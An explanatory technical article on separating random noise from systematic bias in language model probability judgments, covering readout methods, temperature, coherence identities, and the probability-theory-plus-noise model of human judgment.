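# Separating random noise from systematic bias in language model probability judgments

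## What a language model's probability judgment is, and how it can be wrong

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. People ask chatbots, which run on these models, how likely an event is, such as a recession next year or a side effect from a drug. The model's answer is a probability judgment. A single judgment is hard to check, because a forecast of 0.7 is consistent with the event either happening or not. Judgments about logically related events are easier to check, because probability theory restricts which values they can have together, so a mismatch reveals an error before anyone knows the outcome.

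Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed a model sixty days of a stock's returns and asked, each time in a fresh session, how likely the next day's return was to land in a given range. The model gave 0.4000 to a fall of no more than one standard deviation (roughly, a typical day's movement) and 0.3833 to a flat day or a rise of less than one. It gave 0.8167 to the range that covers both. The two smaller ranges do not overlap, so the last number should equal the sum of the others, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. Whatever the stock does next, the errors in the three numbers must together account for this gap, so at least one number is off by 0.0111 or more, though we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

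Perhaps the answers vary by chance. If asked again, the model might give 0.42, 0.39 and 0.79, and over many repetitions the averages might be consistent with one another. Or perhaps the model regularly gives too much probability to wide ranges, in which case the gap would remain even after a thousand repetitions. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts, because averaging repeated answers reduces chance variation but not regular bias. In a small literature, partly borrowed from the psychology of human judgment, researchers have tried to use the inconsistencies themselves to distinguish the two.

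### Three readouts

A language model breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. These are probabilities of text, and the model does not store a probability of recession that a researcher could look up. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a model therefore has no single probability for an answer. A researcher has to choose a readout, which is a way of taking a probability from the model. Three readouts are common.

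The simplest readout is the stated number, which the model writes when the prompt asks for a probability. Another is the answer-token probability. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "Answer with one word: yes or no", and the researcher records the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next token. Li and colleagues add up the variants of "yes" and "no" among the 100 most likely tokens and rescale the two totals so they sum to one. The third readout is the share of sampled answers, where the researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer comes back. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sample sixteen answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the size of each group as the model's confidence.

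A model can give different probabilities for the same event depending on how it is asked. Suppose that everything in a model's training points to a 0.7 chance of rain. The model may write 0.7 when asked for a number, but put nearly all its probability on "yes" when asked for yes or no, because "yes" is more likely to be correct. Nearly all of a hundred sampled answers would then be "yes". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on travel destinations. The model's answers were concentrated on a few destinations when the prompt asked for one at a time, but it spread the probability widely when asked for the whole distribution.

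Matta and colleagues state formally that the randomness in sampled answers comes from the procedure that picks tokens, while the uncertainty in a belief concerns the world, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Researchers who infer a model's confidence from samples have to assume that they do. Experiments with coin flips cast doubt on this assumption. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model could usually judge whether a given coin had produced a list of flips, but when they told it the odds and asked for a flip, its flips were biased toward one side. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that token probabilities can also be biased, with every model tested favouring heads.

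Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the answer token measures. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of "yes" with and without a few sentences of the model's own reasoning before it. When the reasoning is included, the result is the probability of "yes" given that particular reasoning, and another run might have produced different reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly observes that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the whole chain, and that the final token captures only a small part of it. Some commercial providers do not reveal token probabilities at all, which leaves only the probabilities the model states in its answers and the answers sampled from it.

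### Temperature, and why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from the way the software picks tokens. The model assigns each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the odds of "yes" are 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.94. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, giving 2 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.67. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token. The share of sampled answers that are "yes" therefore depends on a setting unrelated to the question. A probability that the model writes out also depends on temperature,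 because its digits are tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model may write 0.70 on one run and 0.65 on the next.

Even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. Server load can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. In a test with 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers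 made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined the token probabilities behind such texts over 50 runs of each configuration. The probabilities varied noticeably between runs when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly at all near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula above, because a small change in a score changes a middling probability a lot but one near 0 or 1 very little. Answer-token readouts are therefore least stable when the model is uncertain.

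Researchers cannot always control these conditions. Andrews and Sarkar report that the providers they used for GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting, and Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence* that the same is true of most reasoning models. For those systems, the variation between repeated answers depends on the settings the provider chose.

### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

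The accuracy of a probability judgment is how close it is to the truth. With dice or simulated data, researchers know the true probability and can measure how far the judgment is from it. With real events, they score the forecast against the outcome, often using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A lower average score is better.

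A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of events over many cases. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives 0.7 should happen. Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it assigns the same probability, its overall rate of correct answers, to every answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about which readout is better calibrated, and finds that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

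Coherence requires only that a set of probabilities follow the rules of probability theory. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates this with a fair coin. Someone who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 is coherent, because the two sum to one, but wrong about both. Coherent answers can even be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and no set of questions would reveal a contradiction in that forecaster's answers.

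A model can be calibrated and still give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right, and a model judges six statements: "it is A", "it is not A", and the same for B and C. Three of the six are always true, so a model that assigns 0.5 to each is perfectly calibrated over the set, but its probabilities for A, B and C add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Such contradictions have practical consequences. Li and colleagues describe a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the statement that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 to the statement that it does not. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both.

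A model's answers can be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, and still be inaccurate. If they break those rules, at least one answer must be wrong, because true probabilities obey them.

### Three things called noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least three phenomena. One is repeat noise, the variation among answers to an identical prompt, which comes from token sampling and the rounding effects described above. Its size differs greatly between systems. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model, each question five times, the answer was the same all five times in 95% of cases, so averaging could remove very little noise.

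Rewording noise is variation among answers to prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Potash, for instance, asked some questions in three versions, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Someone who uses only one version can't detect the effect of its wording by repeating the question, because that effect is constant. Potash asked each version only once, so the differences between versions also include repeat noise.

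Psychologists often use "noise" to mean a random error inside the process that produces a single answer. Suppose a person judges the chance of rain by recalling a hundred similar days and counting the rainy ones. Ninety were rainy, but the person has a 10% chance of misreading each day, whether it was rainy or dry. On average, nine rainy days are counted as dry and one dry day is counted as rainy, so the count is 82. Each new attempt misreads different days, but the count is again near 82. Averaging many attempts therefore gives about 0.82, although the memories support 0.90.

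The errors in this process were random, and rainy days were as likely to be misread as dry ones. The answer is still too low on average, because there were more rainy days to misread. If half the days had been rainy, the errors would have cancelled out on average. The process is therefore both noisy, because its errors are random, and biased, because they shift the average answer.

A similar shift can arise in a model's arithmetic. Researchers often work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a choice between two tokens, this is the difference between their scores at a temperature of 1. A probability of 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.2. If random disturbances are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 1, the probability becomes either 0.96 or 0.77. The average is 0.86, below the original 0.90, because lowering the log-odds by 1 changes the probability more than raising them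 by 1 does.

### A fixed part and a part that varies

These distinctions fit into one line. Write the k-th answer to question i as

answerᵢₖ = pᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢₖ

where pᵢ is the true probability, bᵢ is an error that stays the same however often the researcher asks, and eᵢₖ varies and averages to zero. What counts as fixed depends on what the researcher varies. With one wording throughout, the effect of that wording sits in b; averaging over many wordings moves it into e. Random error inside a single judgment feeds both terms, as scatter in e and as a shift in b.

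If the repetitions are independent and e has standard deviation σ, the average of K answers has an expected squared error of bᵢ² + σ²/K. With a fixed error bᵢ of 0.05 and a σ of 0.10, the expected squared error is 0.0125 for one answer and 0.0029 for the average of 25. Averaging more answers cannot reduce it below 0.0025, the square of the fixed error.

Agreement among repeated answers is poor evidence that they are right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines questions with definite answers, where a model can return the same wrong answer on every sample. On a set of mathematics problems, one model produced 522 distinct answers without a chain of reasoning and 339 with it. Reasoning made the model wrong less often, but it also made the remaining errors more uniform, so a vote among samples was less likely to correct them.

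The fixed part of the error can be the same for every question or vary between questions. If a model states every probability 0.05 too high, a user can correct the answers by subtracting 0.05. If half its answers are 0.10 too high and the other half 0.10 too low, the average error is zero, but every answer is wrong and no single correction helps. Potash distinguishes these cases by calling the shared error "direction" and the variation between questions "spread", and applies both terms to the gap between a model's direct answer and the value implied by its other answers.

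A bias can also follow a common rule and still differ in size from question to question. Shrinkage, a systematic pull toward a middle value such as 0.5, lowers high probabilities, raises low ones and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The misread rainy days produced this pattern. In the stock example, an equal pull toward 0.5 on all three answers would have raised the two smaller numbers and lowered the large one, putting the whole below the sum of its parts. The model instead put the whole above the sum. If chance did not produce that gap, something other than a uniform pull toward the middle did.

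## Coherence identities and what their average deviation measures

The stock forecasts violated a coherence identity, a sum of probabilities of related events that must equal a fixed value under probability theory. The average deviation from an identity over many sets of events can reveal more than a single violation, because random errors cancel out while some biases remain, and the identity determines which ones.

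### The identities

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, asked people six questions about two events, A and B: how likely A was, how likely B was, and how likely it was that both would happen, that at least one would, that A would happen without B, and that B would happen without A. They built eight identities from these six probabilities. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, renumbered the identities Z1 to Z8, and Zhu and Griffiths applied them to language models under those names. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (at least one) and ¬ means "not". The last column gives the number of plus terms minus the number of minus terms.

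| Identity | Sum that should equal zero | Plus terms less minus terms |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A∧B) − P(A∨B) | 0 |
| Z2 | P(A) + P(B∧¬A) − P(B) − P(A∧¬B) | 0 |
| Z3 | P(A) + P(B∧¬A) − P(A∨B) | 1 |
| Z4 | P(B) + P(A∧¬B) − P(A∨B) | 1 |
| Z5 | P(A∧¬B) + P(A∧B) − P(A) | 1 |
| Z6 | P(B∧¬A) + P(A∧B) − P(B) | 1 |
| Z7 | P(A∧¬B) + P(B∧¬A) + P(A∧B) − P(A∨B) | 2 |
| Z8 | P(A∧¬B) + P(B∧¬A) + 2P(A∧B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2 |

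Z3, for example, adds the probability that A happens to the probability that only B happens. Together these cover all the cases where at least one happens, so subtracting P(A∨B) leaves zero.

Three other identities are common in tests of language models. Complementarity requires P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. Additivity over a three-way partition requires P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 when exactly one of the three must be true. The law of total probability requires P(X) to equal the average of X's probability in each situation, weighted by how likely that situation is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts of news events with several of these identities. Their "AndOr" check is Z1, "But" is Z3, "Negation" is complementarity and "ExpEvidence" is the law of total probability.

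### From average answers to average deviations

Suppose a judge, human or machine, has a coherent underlying probability θ for every event, and the judge's answers to a question average a + bθ, with the same a and b for all questions. Then a is the average answer about an event the judge considers impossible (θ = 0), and b is how much the average answer rises as θ goes from 0 to 1.

An identity multiplies each probability by a coefficient cᵢ (usually 1 or −1) and requires the sum to equal some number k, so Σcᵢθᵢ = k. Putting the average answers in place of the underlying probabilities gives

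Σcᵢ(a + bθᵢ) = aΣcᵢ + bΣcᵢθᵢ = aΣcᵢ + bk

and subtracting k gives the average deviation:

**average deviation = aΣcᵢ + (b − 1)k**

The result does not depend on the underlying probabilities, so it is the same for rare and common events. It is also the same however closely A and B depend on each other, as Costello and Watts stress for their own version.

If the noise is unbiased, the answers average to θ, so a = 0 and b = 1, and the average deviation of every identity is zero. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a judge who draws a fresh sample of remembered or imagined cases for each question and reports the share in which the event occurs. The averages of the judge's answers will satisfy the identities, even though the answers on any one occasion rarely will.

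Shrinkage toward 0.5 corresponds to a = d and b = 1 − 2d, so an underlying 0 becomes d on average and an underlying 1 becomes 1 − d. The formula then reduces to d(Σcᵢ − 2k). The deviation is 0 for the balanced identities Z1 and Z2, d for Z3 to Z6, and 2d for Z7 and Z8. Complementarity has two plus terms and k = 1, so it deviates by 0, while a three-way partition has three plus terms and deviates by d.

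With n alternatives instead of three, the answers sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. Costello and Watts give the excess as (n − 1)d because they compare the sum with the judge's own answer for the whole, which averages 1 − d if the whole is certain.

For example, suppose a judge's underlying probabilities are 0.2 for a cloudy and cold day, 0.4 for cloudy but not cold, 0.1 for cold but not cloudy, and 0.3 for neither. With d = 0.1, the judge's average answer for each event is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the event's underlying probability.

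| Question | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy (A) | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Cold (B) | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Cloudy and cold | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Cloudy, not cold | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Cold, not cloudy | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Cloudy or cold | 0.7 | 0.66 |

Z1 is 0.58 + 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0, although all four answers are wrong. Z3 is 0.58 + 0.18 − 0.66 = 0.10, and Z7 is 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.20. The underlying probability of "not cloudy" is 0.4 and the answer is 0.42, so complementarity holds because 0.58 + 0.42 = 1. If the days are divided into cold days, cloudy days that are not cold, and days that are neither, the answers sum to 0.34 + 0.42 + 0.34 = 1.10 instead of 1.

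An identity can detect shrinkage only if it would fail when every answer was 0.5. A shrunken answer is a mixture of the underlying probability, with weight 1 − 2d, and 0.5, with weight 2d. The underlying probabilities are coherent, so any deviation must come from the 0.5 term. If every answer was 0.5, Z1 would hold, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and so would complementarity, but Z3 would fail.

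### Different judges with the same deviations

Z1 to Z8 all have k = 0, so b drops out of the formula and the average deviation is aΣcᵢ. We can use the eight identities to estimate a, but not b. Judges with the same a but very different values of b therefore have the same average deviations, as these values from the formula show.

| Judge | Z1, Z2 | Z3 to Z6 | Z7, Z8 | Complementarity | Three-way partition |
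|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinks toward 0.5 (d = 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Adds 0.1 to every answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Always answers 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The judge who always answers 0.1 ignores the question, yet has the same average deviations as the mild shrinker on all eight identities. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who always answers 0.5 would deviate similarly to people, and they describe 0.5 and 1 as the largest deviations possible. Those are the limits only for shrinkage toward 0.5, since someone who always answered 0.9 would reach 0.9 and 1.8.

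Complementarity distinguishes between several of these judges. A lean toward "yes" raises the answers to both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?", so the two sum to more than 1. Shrinkage raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum does not change. A researcher who has measured Z3 and complementarity can estimate a as the average of Z3, and b as 1 plus the average deviation from complementarity, minus 2a. For the third row of the table, b is 1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1, which is correct because that judge has a lean but no shrinkage.

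Even perfect estimates of a and b do not identify what produced those values. In the probability theory plus noise model, a judge who misreads one remembered case in ten has a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. Zhu and colleagues show that the Bayesian sampler, in which a judge reads every case correctly but adds imaginary cases to a small sample, can produce the same values. This happens, for example, with eight real cases, one imaginary case for the event and one against it. A language model that reported its underlying probability 80% of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time would also match both values. Distinguishing these mechanisms requires other evidence.

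The eight identities are also not all independent. Adding the formulas in the first table shows that Z7 = Z3 + Z5 and Z8 = Z5 + Z6, and subtracting them shows that Z1 = Z3 − Z6 and Z2 = Z3 − Z4. These relations hold for any six numbers. If Z3 to Z6 have the same average, then Z1 and Z2 must average zero, and Z7 and Z8 must average twice the shared value. Costello and Watts test this doubling as a prediction of their model, but it follows from any explanation of equal averages for Z3 to Z6. The real test is therefore whether those four averages are equal.

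### When one line does not fit every question

The formula assumes that the same a and b apply to every question. They might not. People may make more errors with "cloudy and cold" than with "cloudy", for example, because they have to check two things. If answers to "and" and "or" questions shrink by d + Δd and the others by d, Zhu and colleagues show that Z1 deviates on average by

2Δd[P(A∧B) + P(A∨B) − 1]

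With Δd = 0.05, this is only −0.01 for the cloudy and cold pair, but −0.08 for two rare events with probabilities of 0.1 each. Z1 can therefore be nonzero even when the underlying probabilities are coherent, and its average depends on which events the researcher chose.

Errors tied to the form of a question can also cancel out when answers are added. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on items with three possible labels. Its answers averaged 0.047 too high when the question named one label and 0.043 too low when it named two joined by "or". One question of each kind covers all three labels, so the two answers should sum to 1. They summed to 1.004 on average, so checking only that sum would have missed both errors.

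The relation between underlying probability and average answer also doesn't have to be a straight line. For the cloudy and cold pair, the disturbance described earlier, which is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 1, gives average deviations of −0.04 for Z2 and 0.05, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04 for Z3 to Z6. Swapping the labels A and B reverses the sign of Z2, so Z2 would average out over many pairs in no particular order, while Z3 to Z6 would stay positive. Noise that is unbiased in log-odds can therefore look much like shrinkage in these tests.

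Rounding is less of a problem. Costello and Watts simulated a judge with d = 0.25 and a memory of 100 cases, with 10,000 runs for each of 286 combinations of underlying probabilities. The values of Z1 had a single-peaked, roughly symmetric distribution around zero, and rounding each answer to the nearest 0.05 or 0.10 hardly changed that distribution.

### Signed and absolute deviations

A researcher can average deviations with their signs or take absolute values first. If a judge has coherent underlying probabilities and unbiased, normally distributed noise, the signed average approaches zero over many event pairs because positive and negative deviations cancel. For the same judge, the average absolute deviation approaches √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation of the identity, and adding more pairs does not bring it closer to zero. An average absolute deviation above zero therefore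 does not prove that the underlying probabilities conflict.

The average absolute deviation also responds weakly to a small bias. If individual values of Z3 have a standard deviation of 0.10, a coherent judge's average absolute deviation is 0.080. Shrinkage with d = 0.05 shifts the signed average from 0 to 0.05 but raises the average absolute deviation only to 0.090.

The signed average has the opposite weakness, because large errors in different directions can cancel. For complementarity, Li and colleagues report the same signed average, +0.054, for Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, a publicly downloadable model that stated its probabilities as numbers. The absolute average was 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen, so Jev's deviations were mostly in the same direction, while many of Qwen's must have offset each other. Li and colleagues also asked Jev every question twice to see how much its answers varied.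 They estimate that a coherent system with that much variation would have an average absolute deviation of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's.

### How noise adds up, and how many event pairs a test needs

An identity combines the noise of several answers. If the errors are independent and each answer has standard deviation σ, the identity's standard deviation is σ√(Σcᵢ²), where cᵢ is the coefficient of answer i. This is 1.4σ for complementarity, 1.7σ for Z3 to Z6 and for a three-way partition, 2σ for Z1, Z2 and Z7, and 2.8σ for Z8, which counts one answer twice.

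Paleka and colleagues use a version in which noise depends on the probability. They imagine a coherent forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurs, so the variance of an answer is p(1 − p)/n. They set n to 400 and flag a set of forecasts when its deviation exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, which would happen to such a forecaster about 1% of the time. For the cloudy and cold pair, the limit for Z3 is about 0.1. Shrinkage with d = 0.05 moves Z3 by 0.05, so most individual pairs would pass, and the bias would show up only in the signed average over many pairs.

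The number of pairs a researcher needs depends on the ratio of the identity's standard deviation, s, to the average deviation the researcher hopes to detect, δ. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

number of pairs ≈ 7.8 × (s/δ)²

If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting d = 0.05 takes about 24 pairs with Z3, 16 with Z8 and 8 with Z7. Z7 needs fewer pairs than Z3 because its deviation is twice as large, while its noise is only slightly larger.

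Human answers are much noisier. In Costello and Watts's experiments, individual values of Z1 and Z2 had standard deviations of 27 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. If Z3 varies as much, detecting d = 0.05 takes about 250 values, fewer than the 996 and 594 in their two experiments.

Zhu and Griffiths used 24 event pairs. With that many pairs, a test using Z3 can detect a d of 0.05 only if the standard deviation of the Z3 values is about 0.09 or less. At the human standard deviation of 0.28, the test could reliably detect only a d of 0.16 or more. Asking the same questions again would reduce only repeat noise, so more pairs are needed to average out lasting differences between pairs.

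### Why the law of total probability barely registers shrinkage

The identities so far add and subtract answers. The law of total probability also multiplies them:

P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X given z)

where z runs over the possible situations. One of Potash's test items concerns whether a fictional textile plant will close. A newspaper has reported that it will not, and the newspaper may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258, which leaves 0.742 for careless. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

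Potash does not apply shrinkage to this item, but doing so with d = 0.1 raises the direct answer from 0.307 to 0.346. The weights become 0.306 and 0.694, the two conditional probabilities become 0.191 and 0.399, and their weighted average is 0.335. Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average in log-odds. That gap is only about 0.045 here, although shrinkage moved the direct answer by 0.18 on the same scale.

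The gap is small because both sides of the equation move together. If only the conditional probabilities shrank, their weighted average would shrink by exactly as much as the direct answer and there would be no gap at all. What gap there is comes from the weights, which shrinkage pulls toward equality. With two situations, z₁ and z₂, the weighted average minus the direct answer is

d(1 − 2d)[P(X given z₁) + P(X given z₂) − 2P(X)]

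a formula that Zhu and colleagues derive for judges whose conditional answers shrink like any others. The probability theory plus noise model treats conditional answers differently and predicts an average gap of zero. Under either model, the gap vanishes if the two situations are equally likely or if X does not depend on them. With three situations the shrunken weights would sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so the identity could register shrinkage more strongly.

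For the textile plant, the gap is 0.010 on the probability scale. Under the noise formula of Paleka and colleagues, this identity has a standard deviation of 0.030 for a forecaster with 400 simulations per question, which is three times the gap. For Z3 in the cloudy and cold example, the same d produces a deviation of 0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.037.

A lean toward "yes" is easier to detect. Adding 0.1 to all five answers about the textile plant raises the direct answer to 0.407 and the weighted average to 0.476, a gap of 0.28 log-odds. A model can therefore nearly satisfy the law of total probability even when its answers shrink substantially toward 0.5, but a lean of similar size would produce an obvious violation.

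## The probability theory plus noise model

In the example of the misread rainy days, random counting mistakes pulled the answer toward 0.5. Costello and Watts built a model of human judgment on this idea in *Surprisingly Rational* (journal version 2014). In their probability theory plus noise model, people follow a sound procedure but make random mistakes in carrying it out. Psychologists had usually taken regular errors in people's probability judgments as evidence that people rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that do not follow probability theory.

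### How counting errors become a bias

In the model, a judge remembers m episodes, such as past days. For each kind of event, every episode has a mark of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. To estimate an event's probability, the judge reads its mark in every episode and reports the share read as 1. Each reading is wrong with probability d, the reading error rate, which is below 0.5 and the same for both kinds of mark. The judge makes new reading errors each time it estimates a probability.

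Suppose the event happened in a share θ of the episodes. On average, the judge correctly reads a share 1 − d of the mθ marks that are 1, and misreads a share d of the m(1 − θ) marks that are 0. Dividing the expected count by m gives

average answer = θ(1 − d) + (1 − θ)d = (1 − 2d)θ + d

The average answer therefore differs from θ by d(1 − 2θ). The errors cancel on average only if θ is 0.5, and the difference is largest relative to θ for rare events. If it thundered on 2 of 100 remembered days and d is 0.1, the answer averages 0.116, almost six times the remembered share of 0.02.

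Remembering more days makes the judge's answers vary less but does not change their average of 0.116. The standard deviation of the answers is 0.03 with 100 remembered days and 0.003 with 10,000. Averaging 100 separate answers from the judge with 100 days has the same effect. Only a lower d would reduce the bias toward 0.5.

In later versions of the model, the judge draws a random sample of episodes instead of reading them all. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018) show that the average answer is the same for every sample size, so a small sample only makes the answers more variable. They also suggest that people can judge events they have never experienced by imagining episodes and counting those.

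### Conservatism and subadditivity

People tend to give answers that are too high for rare events and too low for common ones, a pattern that psychologists call conservatism. The formula produces this pattern, with the largest errors near 0 and 1. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) checked the formula against experiments in which Zhao, Shah and Osherson showed people sets of 20 coloured shapes and asked how likely a randomly chosen item was to have a certain colour or shape. The true proportions were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. In one experiment the answers averaged 0.31, 0.58 and 0.86, and the formula with d = 0.05 gives 0.32, 0.59 and 0.86.

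People also tend to give the parts of an event more probability in total than the whole, which is known as subadditivity. In the noise model, the average answer for each event includes an added d, so the average answers for n parts that cannot occur together add up to (n − 1)d more than the average answer for the whole. With d = 0.1, an event with an underlying probability of 0.6 gets an average answer of 0.58. Three equal parts get 0.26 each, or 0.78 in total, and six equal parts get 0.18 each, or 1.08 in total.

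Tversky and Koehler explained subadditivity by arguing that listing an event's parts draws attention to each of them. They needed a separate assumption to explain why people's answers for an event and its opposite add up to about 1 on average. The noise model works without this assumption, because shrinking both answers toward 0.5 doesn't change their sum when it is 1.

### How often noise alone produces the conjunction fallacy

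People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. More than 85% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

In the noise model, the answers to the two questions come from separate counts, each with its own reading errors. The count for the conjunction can therefore be higher by chance, even if it is lower on average. Suppose a judge remembers 100 days, 30 of them cold. The table shows roughly how often the judge would rate "cloudy and cold" above "cold" because of reading errors alone.

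| Cold days that were also cloudy | d = 0.1 for both | d = 0.25 for both | d = 0.1 for "cold", 0.15 for "cloudy and cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 2% | 18% | 12% |
| 25 of 30 | 14% | 31% | 33% |
| All 30 | 45% | 47% | 63% |

In the first cell, the judge counts on average 34 cold days and 26 days that are both cloudy and cold. The difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the second count exceeds the first only if the difference falls about two standard deviations below its mean. If every cold day is also cloudy, the two counts have the same distribution and either is equally likely to be higher. With a single error rate, the fallacy therefore cannot occur more than half the time.

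How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends mainly on how close the conjunction's probability is to that of its less likely part. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants about Mr F., a randomly chosen man, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the conjunction was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55, the figure was 29%. Heart attacks are more common in older men, so the first conjunction is closer in probability to the heart attack alone.

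Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) tested this by joining a statement about Linda to a statement about another person, so that nobody could resemble the combination. People committed the fallacy just as often.

To explain rates above 50%, Costello and Watts gave conjunctions and disjunctions ("or" events) a higher error rate, d + Δd, because recognising them takes two decisions instead of one. The average answer for the conjunction then exceeds the average answer for A when

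Δd[1 − 2P(A∧B)] > (1 − 2d)[P(A) − P(A∧B)]

This requires a conjunction whose probability is below 0.5 and close to that of A. In the table's last column, Δd is 0.05. With that value, if all 30 cold days were cloudy, the average answers would be 0.34 for "cold" and 0.36 for "cloudy and cold", and the fallacy would be more common than the correct order.

The model's deviations from probability theory also depend on the assumption that the judge reads "cloudy and cold" as a category of its own, with its own symmetric errors. A judge who instead checked each day separately for cloud and for cold would mistake a clear, warm day for a cloudy and cold one only if both checks failed, which has a probability of 0.01 when d is 0.1. On average, that judge's answers would satisfy every identity from Z1 to Z8, because the two checks define a coherent set of readings.

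Some direct evidence suggests that judgments of conjunctions are noisier than judgments of single events. When Costello and Watts asked people to answer in days out of 100, the standard deviation between people averaged 0.22 for conjunctions and 0.16 for single events. When they asked for probabilities, the two averages hardly differed.

### The weather experiments

The main evidence for the model comes from two experiments on Irish weather in Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational*. In the first, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, such as cloudy and cold, or sunny and frosty. About half gave the probability of each kind of weather on a random day, and the rest imagined 100 days and said how many would have it. All answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Z1 averaged 0.66 points, although the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the corresponding fallacy for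 "or" in 51%.

The second experiment added the "and not" questions required for the other identities. Costello and Watts excluded two people who answered almost every question with 0 or 100, then analysed answers from 66 students about nine pairs of events.

| Identity | Prediction with one error rate | Mean, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 0 | −3.90 |
| Z2 | 0 | 3.82 |
| Z3 | d | 25.37 |
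| Z4 | d | 22.51 |
| Z5 | d | 26.50 |
| Z6 | d | 26.23 |
| Z7 | 2d | 48.74 |
| Z8 | 2d | 52.72 |

The balanced identities differ greatly from the rest, and Z3 to Z6 are close to one another. Costello and Watts argued that heuristics could not explain this difference, because a heuristic gives no reason for the errors in four different answers to cancel. The average values of Z1 and Z2 were no further from zero for people who committed more fallacies.

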